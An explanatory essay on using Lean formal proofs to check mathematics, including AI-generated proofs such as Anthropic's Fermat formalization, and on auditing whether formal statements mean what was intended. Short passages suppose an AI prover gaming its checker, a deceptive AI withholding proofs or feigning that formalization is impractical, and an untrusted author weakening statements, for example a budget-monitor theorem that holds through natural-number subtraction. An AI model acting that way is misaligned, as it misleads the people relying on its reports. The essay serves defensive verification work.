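In words, for every i greater than 0, the i-th Ext group of the space of measures and V is zero. But the resemblance proves little, because the meaning of the symbols depends on the project's definitions. DeDeo (2023), in *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience*, quotes a lecture in which Commelin pointed out that the team could have done "something very evil" or "something very stupid", such as defining every Ext group to be zero. The theorem would then be true by definition, the kernel would accept it, and a list of its axioms would show nothing unusual.

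For a theorem with a simple statement, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, Commelin recommends reading every definition. Very cautious readers can also check the notation and look for invisible characters, which some intermediate statements in the Liquid Tensor Experiment use to trigger automation. But the project's main theorem depends on more than 1,000 definitions by the count in Commelin's talks, and on several thousand according to Commelin and Topaz, most of them from Mathlib. Commelin considers it unrealistic to check them all by hand.

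Four days after the project ended, Commelin and Adam Topaz discussed how to gather evidence that they had verified what they claimed. In a thread called *examples*, Commelin wrote that he had first suggested moving all the relevant definitions into a separate folder, but that this would quickly have become messy. Topaz proposed a folder of examples showing that the defined objects behave as mathematicians expect. The result was five short files, which the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains for readers with little experience of Lean. The kernel checks every example, so readers only have to judge whether the examples state the right facts.

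Some examples settle the matter almost completely. The file on real numbers proves that Lean's version is an ordered field without gaps, and that any other such field is a copy of it. Anyone who accepts that description of the real numbers can ignore how Lean constructs them. For the measures, the team wrote a second definition closer to the textbook one and proved that it agrees with the first. The file on p-Banach spaces, the kind of space V is, proves that they have the properties they should and also constructs one. If the definition were so strict that nothing satisfied it, a theorem about every p-Banach space would be true but empty, and the constructed example rules this out.

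The file on Ext contains a standard first exercise, which is to show that the first Ext group of ℤ/n (the whole numbers with arithmetic modulo n) with itself is a copy of ℤ/n. When n is 2, that group has two elements, which correspond to the two ways of building a group of four elements from two copies of ℤ/2, namely arithmetic modulo 4 and pairs of numbers modulo 2. If the team had defined every Ext group to be zero, this example would be false and the kernel would have rejected any proof of it.

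A dishonest author could get around that exercise by defining Ext correctly for ordinary groups, which the exercise covers, and as zero for condensed groups, which the theorem is about. Another result in the same file rules this out. It shows that, wherever the definition applies, Ext has a "universal property", a description that only the genuine Ext groups satisfy.

Commelin and Topaz call this way of judging definitions abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation. If the formal objects pass a varied set of tests, the simplest explanation is that they are the intended ones. Mathematicians often judge long proofs similarly, by asking whether the ideas seem strong enough and whether the result holds in examples. With a formal proof, they need this kind of judgement only for the definitions. Testing definitions on examples is one of several ways to audit a formal statement.

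### How far the example carries over

The project is a good model for deciding when to ask for a formal proof. Scholze had an exact statement, a proof that few people could or would read, and a result that others would use without checking. Lean took the place of an expert reader who would have been very hard to find. The formalization took about a year and a half and a team of volunteers, whom Scholze's reputation helped to attract.

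The project is a weaker model for judging a proof from an untrusted source. Commelin and Topaz say that definitions rarely make a theorem trivial by accident, because an honest mathematician writing a formal proof still relies on a mental picture of the objects. In this project, people wrote the definitions and chose the examples used to check them. An AI system that did both could choose examples that don't reveal the faults in its definitions. Readers would have to think of their own tests, which the Lean community encourages even for this project.

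Scholze's confidence also came partly from watching the team work. After the project ended, he said the first half had "radically changed" his confidence, because he could see the team follow his manuscript line by line and catch small slips. The second half did not increase it, though he joked that it was already at 100%. He thought checking all the definitions was unfeasible, and found it easier to convince himself that the project contained enough ideas for a proof. An AI system might produce a finished formal proof without people reading through the argument in this way.

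DeDeo, who studies reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, compares testing a formal definition to running experiments on a black box. Mathematicians who disagree about what a theorem means can argue until they settle on the right definitions, but he finds it unclear what reaching such an agreement with a machine would involve. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the team could ask Scholze what he meant, and textbooks already described how Ext groups should behave. Researchers who receive a formal theory of friendliness would have to decide for themselves whether its definition of "good for people" was the one they wanted, with no standard exercises to test it on.

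## Getting a formal proof from an AI system

The volunteers of the Liquid Tensor Experiment took a year and a half to produce their formal proof. In July 2026 Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician Scholze had first asked about a computer check, got a formal proof from an AI system in about four hours. He describes this in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog.

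On 11 July a contact sent Buzzard a twelve-page document written by Sol, an OpenAI model, with a purported answer to a question Alexander Grothendieck had raised about sixty years earlier. In a finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same is true of finite group schemes, the counterpart of finite groups in algebraic geometry. The document described a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails.

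Buzzard replied immediately that he would not read informal mathematics written by AI, and asked for all of it in Lean. Four hours later he heard that Fable, an Anthropic model, had formalized it in 1,076 lines. Lean is also a programming language, so he skimmed the file to make sure it wouldn't delete anything from his hard drive. Then he spent less than five minutes checking that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. After that he knew the counterexample was right, without having studied the argument.

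### How a prover works

An AI prover is a language model connected to a proof assistant such as Lean. Given a formal statement to prove, the model proposes a tactic or a complete proof. Lean checks the proposal and either accepts it or returns an error message, which the model can use in its next attempt. This repeats until Lean accepts a complete proof or the compute runs out.

Take the claim that if n is less than 5, then 2n is less than 10:

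```
theorem double (n : Nat) (h : n < 5) : 2 * n < 10 := by
  omega
```

A model might first try `exact Nat.two_mul_lt_ten h`, which cites a plausible-sounding theorem that doesn't exist. Lean can't find the name and reports an error. The model might then try `exact h`, and Lean reports that h is a proof of n < 5 when the goal is 2 * n < 10. The third attempt, `omega`, calls a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, which builds a proof term that the kernel accepts.

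Developers also use this cycle for training. Google DeepMind described one of the best-known examples, AlphaProof, in the 2025 *Nature* paper *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof's model learned first from code and mathematical text, and then learned which tactics tend to work from human-written proofs in Lean. There were too few of these proofs for large-scale practice, so DeepMind had another model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement to practise on.

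AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching through a tree of possible tactics. Whenever Lean accepted a result, training made the successful choices more likely, and the improved model retried problems it had failed to solve. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on those before retrying the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. It needed up to three days for a problem, while the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

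A team led from Princeton released Goedel-Prover-V2 with its weights in 2025. It writes a whole proof at once and can then revise it in response to Lean's error messages. On miniF2F, a standard set of competition-style problems, its larger model solved 88.1% with 32 attempts at each problem. Letting it revise its proofs as well raised this to 90.4%. Other systems don't need a specially trained prover. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2025) describes several cooperating agents that use general language models with access to Lean's tools, and can work alone or with a human expert.

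### Why a made-up step does little harm

When the reward in training comes from Lean instead of human raters, a persuasive but invalid proof earns nothing. (A prover that finds a fault in the checker can still earn a reward it doesn't deserve.)

The same difference matters after training. Suppose a prover finds a valid proof of some theorem in one attempt out of a hundred. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give a 95% chance of at least one valid proof, and Lean identifies it. If the prover instead wrote 300 informal arguments of the same quality, about three would be sound, and a reader who chose the most convincing might well choose an unsound one. With Lean, the failed attempts use only computing time, because no person has to read them.

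This lets people use a prover that is unreliable, or even one they distrust, provided that they check the theorem statement themselves.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

A single model working through one file can handle a competition problem. A research proof may need thousands of intermediate results in fields that Mathlib barely covers, so developers divide the work among many agents. Anthropic took this approach to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

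Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a question from one reviewer exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, eventually with Richard Taylor's help. Formalizing the repaired proof looked likely to take many years. Kevin Buzzard has led a public project to formalize it in Lean since 2024, with funding until 2029. The goal for that period is only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

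Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how agents running on its Claude models completed a formal proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. The company published it in September. The proof follows Wiles's strategy. A solution to Fermat's equation would give rise to an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation) with strange properties. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Ken Ribet then shows that a modular form of a particularly simple kind must also exist, but none does.

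The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University research group DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me is built around a shared tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. One of its designers, Tianyi Peng, also works at Anthropic.

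On Prove2Me each theorem statement has its own entry, called a card. The work on a card goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent writes the statement in Lean and posts it.
2. Other agents usually check whether it is true as written.
3. An agent proves it, either directly or by assuming some simpler statements, which get cards of their own.
4. Lean checks this proof against the simpler statements, whether or not anyone has proved them yet.
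5. When the last of the simpler statements has a proof, the platform marks the original one as proved, and the change can pass further up the graph.

The graph must contain no loops, since otherwise two statements could each rest on the other and neither would be proved. Dozens of agents can work on it at once, because each needs only the statements on the neighbouring cards. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, `sorry` allowed the same division of labour, but here the agents also decided how to divide the proof. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean or mathematics, though they sometimes suggested priorities.

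The agents made plenty of mistakes. On the ninth day one of them found that a statement was false as written, and within three hours the agents had corrected it and proved everything in that branch. On the last morning, an agent approved a lemma after arguing for one case without calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent discovered that it had approved a different false lemma by cancelling a multiplication that can't always be cancelled. (On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are different times, but doubling either of them gives 2.)

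These reviews saved effort, but the correctness of the final result didn't depend on them. If everyone had missed a false lemma, agents would have wasted time trying to prove it, and every part of the proof that relied on it would have remained unproved. An informal argument built by the same agents would not have had this protection, since two of the false lemmas had already persuaded a reviewer.

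The final theorem depends on 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems that the agents proved. The code is about 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof.

### How Anthropic checked the result

When the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent warned the team not to call it formalized yet. Prove2Me had checked each card separately, so a fault in how it linked them could have left a gap. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, or if any `sorry` remains. It also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the project's version.

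Anthropic then checked the proof with two tools written by others. Comparator, from the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, confirmed that the proof establishes exactly the statement in a short reference file that relies only on Mathlib. It also ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. Nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepted every declaration, after small changes that made it faster without altering its logical rules. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat these checks on the public code. Buzzard, who received the proof before publication, said that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

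The result is hard to use for anything else. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and moving to a slightly newer version of Lean meant changing about a quarter of the proof files. The published code has no explanatory comments. Many of the famous theorems in it are proved only in the restricted form that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. None of this matters to a reader who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but a textbook would be better for learning why it is true.

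### The Stacks Project

Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom Math, a start-up, announced in November 2026 that its agents had translated the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project into about 16 million lines of Lean. The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. The company gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find tasks they could do in parallel. One of its Lean experts also taught them what good formal mathematics looks like.

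Readers of the Fermat proof can ignore almost everything except one line, which they can compare with a statement that was already in Mathlib. The Stacks Project has thousands of theorems, and people will want to use them individually. Any of the formal statements might differ from the text it translates, and Mathlib has no reference version of most of them because algebraic geometry was one of the largest gaps in formal mathematics. The kernel can confirm that all 16 million lines are valid, but not that they match the book. A badly wrong definition will often make later theorems impossible to prove, so proving those theorems is some evidence that the definitions are right, but an agent that writes both the definitions and the theorems can adjust one to fit the other.

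### What the requester has to decide

It is safest for the person requesting a formal proof to write the theorem statement, or at least approve it, before the search begins, and then keep it where the prover can't change it. Lean's public problem pages work this way. For example, *A counterexample to the periodic tiling conjecture* supplies a finished theorem statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Buzzard instead read the statement after the search, which was quick because the statement was short and he knew the subject.

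The requester also has to decide whether the prover may add definitions. It can add any number inside the proof, as long as the final statement doesn't depend on them. The restricted definitions in the Fermat project can't weaken its conclusion, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. If the statement needs a concept that Mathlib lacks, someone has to define it, and the requester must read that definition as carefully as the theorem. The researchers with the oracle's two hundred pages would face this problem immediately, because Mathlib has no definition of a safe AI system.

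The requester should normally allow only Lean's three standard axioms, but may also want to let the prover assume a known result. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Its argument relied on a deep theorem from the 1960s whose proof takes over a hundred pages. Within a week, as the Xena Project recounts, the company Logical Intelligence had used its AI system to prove formally that this theorem implies the counterexample. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version, written with Sol, that assumed nothing beyond the axioms and had taken three weeks and 1.2 million lines. The conditional proof took much less work, and it was enough for anyone who already accepted the older theorem. Such an assumption should appear in the formal statement, where readers can see it.

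The last decision is how much to spend. Published figures vary enormously:

| Formal proof | Date | Lines of Lean | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem of the 2025 Putnam competition | December 2025 | 652 | 110 minutes, 7 million tokens |
| Erdős distance counterexample, without assumptions | June 2026 | 1.2 million | Three weeks |
| Grothendieck counterexample | July 2026 | 1,076 | About four hours |
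| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | About 13 million | 11 days, about 6 billion output tokens |

These figures leave out much of the work. The 11 days don't include Anthropic's failed early attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final Fermat proof, not counting boilerplate. Different developers may also count tokens differently. Machine Heart's *How Meta’s AI Consumed 183 Billion Tokens to Build a Massive Lean Library* reports more than 183 billion tokens for ATLAS, Meta's translation of 26 mathematics textbooks, which is thirty times Anthropic's figure for a much smaller body of code.

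### How far provers now reach

Provers have improved quickly on problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. In 2025 Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 of the more than 600 past problems in PutnamBench. That December, Axiom Math's prover solved 8 of the 12 new problems before the contest ended and the other 4 in the following days, according to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

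By the middle of 2026, AI systems were producing formal proofs of new results. OpenAI claimed to have solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Anyone requesting a proof needs that number to set a budget. If a $2,000 search solves one problem in ten, a solution costs $20,000 on average, and nobody can know in advance which problem will be solved.

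Formal proofs then accompanied two famous claims in mathematics, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and an Anthropic researcher's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November. Large formalization projects are also becoming possible on ordinary budgets. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

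The Fermat result is weaker evidence about AI's ability to discover proofs than its size suggests, because the agents had a published proof to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalization. Formalization is the more relevant skill for checking an oracle's argument, because the oracle has already supplied the argument in writing and the prover's task is to turn it into Lean. But experts had long since repaired the gap in Wiles's proof, whereas an oracle's argument might contain a gap that nobody can repair.

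### What a failed search shows

A prover's failure to find a proof shows very little. The statement may be false, or true but too hard for the prover. It may also be a bad translation of a true claim, or its proof may need so much missing background that the prover ran out of budget before starting the main argument. Some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of set theory.

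A failed search is stronger evidence that no proof exists if the prover was likely to find one that did. Suppose a requester thinks a statement has a 50% chance of being provable, and the prover finds 20% of the proofs that exist. After a failed search, the probability that there is a proof falls only to 44%. With a prover that finds 95% of existing proofs, it would fall to about 5%. For a new kind of problem, the requester has no good way of knowing which of these success rates is closer to the prover's actual rate.

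Provers are also poor judges of difficulty. In the Fermat project, agents estimated that one step would take weeks, and it took two hours and sixteen minutes. They estimated a few days for another lemma before one of them noticed that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. According to Meta's (2026) slides about ATLAS, agents commonly fail by repeating the same strategy or by giving up as soon as they find that the library lacks something they need. Neither has anything to do with whether the theorem is true. If Anthropic had stopped after its first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, it would have failed to find a formal proof of a theorem that mathematicians had proved three decades earlier.

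A disproof is much more useful than a failed proof attempt, so it makes sense to have the prover also try to prove the statement's negation, as AlphaProof did in training. Shortly before the Grothendieck episode, Buzzard gave a company called Logos an AI-written account of some standard theory to formalize. Its system returned an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. The account had described a standard construction wrongly, and Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read it. If the system had only reported that it couldn't formalize the argument, he wouldn't have known whether the fault was in the text or the software.

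A deceptive AI system can also withhold a proof it could have found, or claim that formalization is impractical and offer a persuasive explanation instead. The researchers with the two hundred pages should not lower their standard of evidence because a proof search failed. They can ask for the unfinished graph, which shows which lemmas have proofs and which are still assumptions, and then put more compute and their own attention into the unproved ones.

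## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

A proof that the kernel has accepted can still mislead readers if its theorem is misstated, because the kernel rules out bad steps but checks only the theorem as written. People therefore have to check separately for fidelity, the degree to which a formal statement matches what its author or reader meant.

A prover can raise the share of bad statements among the results people see. Suppose an AI system translates 1,000 claims into Lean and makes 100 of them too weak. Weak statements are easier to prove, so the prover might succeed on 90% of those but only 20% of the faithful ones. It would then prove 90 weak statements and 180 faithful ones, so a third of the accepted theorems would be weaker than intended.

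*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, solved a Lean version of one of Paul Erdős's problems. The Lean version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Common faults

Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem true of nothing:

```
theorem impossible (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : 7 < n) : n = 1000 := by
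  omega
```

No number is both less than 5 and greater than 7. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel accepts this proof and would also accept a proof that n is 2,000. Contradictions in real formal statements are harder to spot. One competition problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version in the FormalMath benchmark applies this condition to every n, including 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence meets that condition, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any number theory.

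A statement can also have a condition too few or too many. This theorem says that halving an even number and doubling the result gives back the original number:

```
theorem half (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 0) : 2 * (n / 2) = n := by
  omega
```

Without the hypothesis `h`, which says that n is even, the statement is false, because division of natural numbers rounds down and 3 would give 2. No proof exists, so the requester loses only the effort spent searching for one. With an extra hypothesis `n < 100`, the theorem would still be true but would cover only fifty numbers, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. Extra conditions are therefore the greater danger when the author is untrustworthy. A condition missing from inside a hypothesis can be just as bad, because the hypothesis then demands too much, as the sequence problem shows.

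Quantifiers in the wrong order can turn a strong claim into an empty one. Let `used t` be the amount of memory a program uses at time t. Someone who wants to know that memory use stays below some fixed limit might receive this:

```
theorem bounded (used : Nat → Nat) : ∀ t, ∃ limit, used t ≤ limit :=
  fun t => ⟨used t, Nat.le_refl (used t)⟩
```

The statement requires only that a limit exist at each time, so the limit can change from one moment to the next. The proof sets the limit to the current memory use. The intended claim, `∃ limit, ∀ t, used t ≤ limit`, is that one limit works at all times, which is false for a program whose memory use keeps growing.

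A definition may not match its name:

```
def IsPrimeNumber (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
```

A definition that requires every divisor of n to be either 1 or n looks like the school definition of a prime number, but 1 satisfies it, and mathematicians don't count 1 as prime. Calling the definition "prime" has no effect on what Lean does with it. An author could name a property `IsSafe` and define it as `True`, and every plan would then provably satisfy `IsSafe`.

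Finally, Lean has conventions that differ from ordinary mathematical usage. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns values where mathematicians would say that there is none. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative number. Suppose a developer promises that a system fails at most 1% of its tests:

```
example (failures : ℝ) : failures / 0 ≤ 0.01 := by
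  norm_num
```

Here ℝ stands for the real numbers. A system that has never taken a test meets the standard, because Lean defines division by 0 as 0, which makes the system's failure rate 0. The same convention sometimes exposes a missing condition. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) prove that an engineer can recover an unknown quantity by dividing a system's output by its input. If the input is 0, the division gives 0 whatever the quantity is, so the proof requires an explicit hypothesis that the input isn't 0.

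### A budget that can't be exceeded

Suppose an AI agent can buy computing time, and a monitor is supposed to keep its spending within a budget. The developers ask for a proof that the agent never overspends, and receive this:

```
theorem never_overspends (budget used : Nat) : budget - used ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le (budget - used)
```

The formal statement looks right. The amount left in the budget is never negative, so the agent can't have spent more than it was given. Lean accepts the proof, and its list of axioms contains nothing unusual.

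But `Nat` contains only the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its subtraction stops at 0. If the budget is 10 and the agent has spent 12, then 10 − 12 is 0, and 0 ≥ 0 is true. The theorem holds even though the agent has overspent by 2. Its proof uses only the fact that every natural number is at least 0.

Replacing the conclusion with `used ≤ budget` fixes the arithmetic, since 12 ≤ 10 is false. (Using integers, where 10 − 12 is −2, would also work.) The new statement has no proof, however, which reveals another fault. `budget` and `used` are any two numbers, and the monitor doesn't appear in the theorem at all. A correct version has to say what the monitor does:

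```
def spend (budget used cost : Nat) : Nat :=
  if used + cost ≤ budget then used + cost else used

theorem spend_le (budget used cost : Nat) (h : used ≤ budget) :
    spend budget used cost ≤ budget := by
  unfold spend
  split <;> omega
```

The function `spend` takes the budget, the amount already used and the cost of a new request, and returns the new total. If the request would exceed the budget, the monitor refuses it and the total stays the same. With a budget of 10 and 8 already used, a request for 4 leaves the total at 8. The theorem is that if spending was within the budget before a request, it is still within the budget afterwards.

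The developers wanted to know about a whole series of requests, so the final statement should be:

```
theorem never_overspends (budget : Nat) (costs : List Nat) :
    costs.foldl (spend budget) 0 ≤ budget
```

Here `foldl` starts with a total of 0 and applies `spend` to each cost in turn. The proof applies `spend_le` once for each item in the list. The theorem now covers this particular monitor for every possible list of requests, but it can't show that the recorded costs match the bills.

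### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested how faithfully AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. Their main system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could request drafts from a specialised translator, search for names in Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. It had to write only the statements, with `sorry` in place of proofs. Of its 227 outputs, 198 (87.2%) compiled, meaning that Lean could interpret them as well-formed statements.

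The researchers accepted an output as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. Only 131 outputs (57.7%) passed. Three human reviewers examined all 67 outputs that compiled but failed this test. By majority vote, they judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. Almost a quarter of the textbook statements had been turned into Lean that compiled but had a different meaning. An expert also checked 70 of the accepted outputs and found 3 that should have failed.

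Lean's error messages helped the agent write more faithful statements, but also led it to write many more unfaithful ones that compiled. With no tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages alone, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but failed the fidelity test rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps editing a statement until the errors disappear can easily remove part of its meaning. When agents with error messages finished in one or two steps, the judges accepted 83% of the results, compared with 11.5% when they took 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements also take more steps, so the editing may not be the whole cause, but a long series of repairs is a good reason to read the result closely.

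Newer models do much better. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had one attempt at translating each statement, without tools. Of their translations, 94.3% and 96.0% compiled, and GPT-5.2, judging alone, accepted 83.3% for each model. It rejected 54 that compiled, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real translation errors in only 4 of those. That review misses about one error in six, Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody checked the accepted translations. The two translating models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Still, translation now seems fairly reliable for standard mathematics whose concepts are already in Mathlib. These results are much weaker evidence about a new theory whose author has to invent the definitions.

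One of the four errors occurred when Claude Opus 5.5 was translating a claim about how many essentially different groups of a certain kind have n elements. (A group is a set with a suitable multiplication.) Comparing two groups in Lean requires specifying the multiplication for each, and Lean's elaborator filled in the same default every time. All the groups therefore counted as the same, and for n = 4 the statement became 2 = 1. The error was hard to spot because the default multiplication didn't appear in the text that a reviewer would read.

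Benchmarks that researchers use to compare provers also contain faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, many of them about possible division by zero or subtraction that stops at 0. In 398 cases the checkers proved that something was wrong, including 79 statements with a concrete counterexample. Half of the 398 were axioms in a single benchmark. These numbers aren't an error rate, because many of the versions are copies of one another and most warnings are only suspicions. They do show that benchmarks still need an audit after they have been published and widely used.

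### Auditing a statement

The requester can audit the statement in several steps. Each catches some faults and lets others through, and the cheaper ones come first.

The first step is to use definitions from Mathlib wherever possible. Its maintainers have reviewed them, and thousands of theorems depend on them, so a badly wrong one would probably have caused problems already. This removes most opportunities to define a concept incorrectly, but someone can still choose the wrong concept. For example, Mathlib's `HasSum` requires a series of real numbers to have the same sum in any order, which excludes series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... that converge only in their usual order. Zhang and colleagues found a translation that used `HasSum` for a claim about ordinary convergence, and so covered fewer series than the textbook did.

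Next, the auditor reads the theorem and every new definition, including definitions used by other definitions. Mejari and colleagues recommend doing this while the proof is still a `sorry`, comparing each symbol with the original claim. In *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare the objects and quantifiers, the stated and unstated assumptions, the dimensions, the order of indices, and the direction and strength of the conclusion in their riskiest statements. The auditor should also turn off a Lean feature that can treat a mistyped name as a new variable without giving an error.

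Careful reading catches swapped quantifiers, extra conditions and misleading names, but it is less good at catching errors caused by unfamiliar conventions. One textbook statement in *Beyond Compilation* is that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The statement was meant to cover only invertible matrices, but Mathlib defines the inverse of any other matrix as 0. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity. The three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

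The third step is to prove that something satisfies all the hypotheses together. For the theorem `impossible` above, this would mean proving `∃ n : Nat, n < 5 ∧ 7 < n`, which is impossible. The same test would have caught a fault in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. One problem involves an infinite word that repeats after N letters and after no smaller number. The Lean version did not exclude 0 from the smaller numbers. Every word is unchanged by a shift of 0 letters, so no word could meet the condition.

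A single example is weak evidence because it may be trivial. A budget of 0 and spending of 0 satisfy the hypothesis of `spend_le`, but the developers learn nothing from them about a working system. The auditor should choose an example that resembles the cases people care about, and check that the hypotheses don't exclude any important cases.

The fourth step is to prove consequences and special cases that ought to hold, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment's example files did for Scholze's theorem. A test of `IsPrimeNumber` on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would immediately reveal that it accepts 1. For the monitor, the developers would expect an affordable request to go through:

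```
theorem allows (budget used cost : Nat) (h : used + cost ≤ budget) :
    spend budget used cost = used + cost := by
  simp [spend, h]
```

This matters because a monitor that refused every request would also satisfy `never_overspends`. Tests of this kind are the best protection against definitions that are too weak or too strict, but they find only the faults somebody thinks to test for. The auditor should choose the tests without help from the statement's author.

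Then the auditor asks a prover to prove the negation. If it succeeds, the statement is false, usually because of a missing condition or a convention such as how the inverse of a matrix is defined. The proof often provides a clear counterexample. Isabelle has long had tools that search for counterexamples automatically, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues supply one for Lean. But this step can't catch a statement that is true but too weak, such as `budget - used ≥ 0` for natural numbers in Lean, which holds even when `used` exceeds `budget` because subtraction stops at zero.

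For weak statements, it is more useful to remove something important and see whether the proof still works. If the developers replace the monitor with an arbitrary function and can still prove the theorem, the theorem wasn't about the monitor. A simple check for unused variables can catch the same kind of fault. In one of the agent's translations in *Beyond Compilation*, a condition was supposed to require that a function send every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point. The agent instead wrote that for every loop there is some loop that can shrink to a point. This is always true, because a loop that stays in one place can always shrink to a point. A check for unused variables could flag the mistake, because the condition never used the original loop after introducing it with "for every".

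The last step, which takes the most work, is to have a second party formalize the claim from the original text without seeing the first version, and then to prove the two versions equivalent. This catches slips that only one party made. It also exposes unstated choices on which the versions differ, because the equivalence proof will get stuck there. Zhang and colleagues had software search for equivalence proofs for 183 pairs of accepted translations. It found proofs for 113 pairs. The other 70 remain undecided, because the search may have been too short.

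A proof that two formal statements are equivalent may not show that they mean the same thing. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so if A and B both have proofs, "A if and only if B" is trivial to prove even when A is about budgets and B is about triangles. The checker that Zhang and colleagues used for later comparisons therefore rejects a proof that doesn't use its hypothesis. A stronger method is to compare the definitions instead of the finished theorems, for example by proving that two versions of `spend` give the same result for every input. Even then, two people can misunderstand the original in the same way, and two copies of one AI model are especially likely to.

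Independent versions sometimes differ because the original claim was inexact. Mejari and colleagues formalized a lemma from a standard engineering textbook, that one can recover a random noise signal from the disturbance it causes. Lean would not accept a step that changed the order of an infinite sum without a justification. When the researchers looked for one, they found that the lemma holds with probability one but not for every signal. If the signal doubles with each step back in time, the disturbance can be zero throughout, and one cannot recover the signal from it. An auditor who finds such a gap has to decide which claim is wanted. Of the 227 textbook statements in *Beyond Compilation*, nine were false as printed.

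Once the statement passes the audit, the auditor can use it as the reference file for Comparator. The audit doesn't cover the proof's accompanying prose, which may overstate what was proved.

### Can AI systems judge fidelity?

Most of this audit takes skilled people a lot of time, which is a reason to ask another AI system whether the statement is faithful. AI judges do quite well on ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues applied their two-judge test to 59 translations by Aristotle, and it agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of them, at least as often as the reviewers agreed with one another. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI fidelity score to decide whether a Lean result should count as evidence about a step in a written proof. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3%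 for GPT-5.4 reading the proofs directly.

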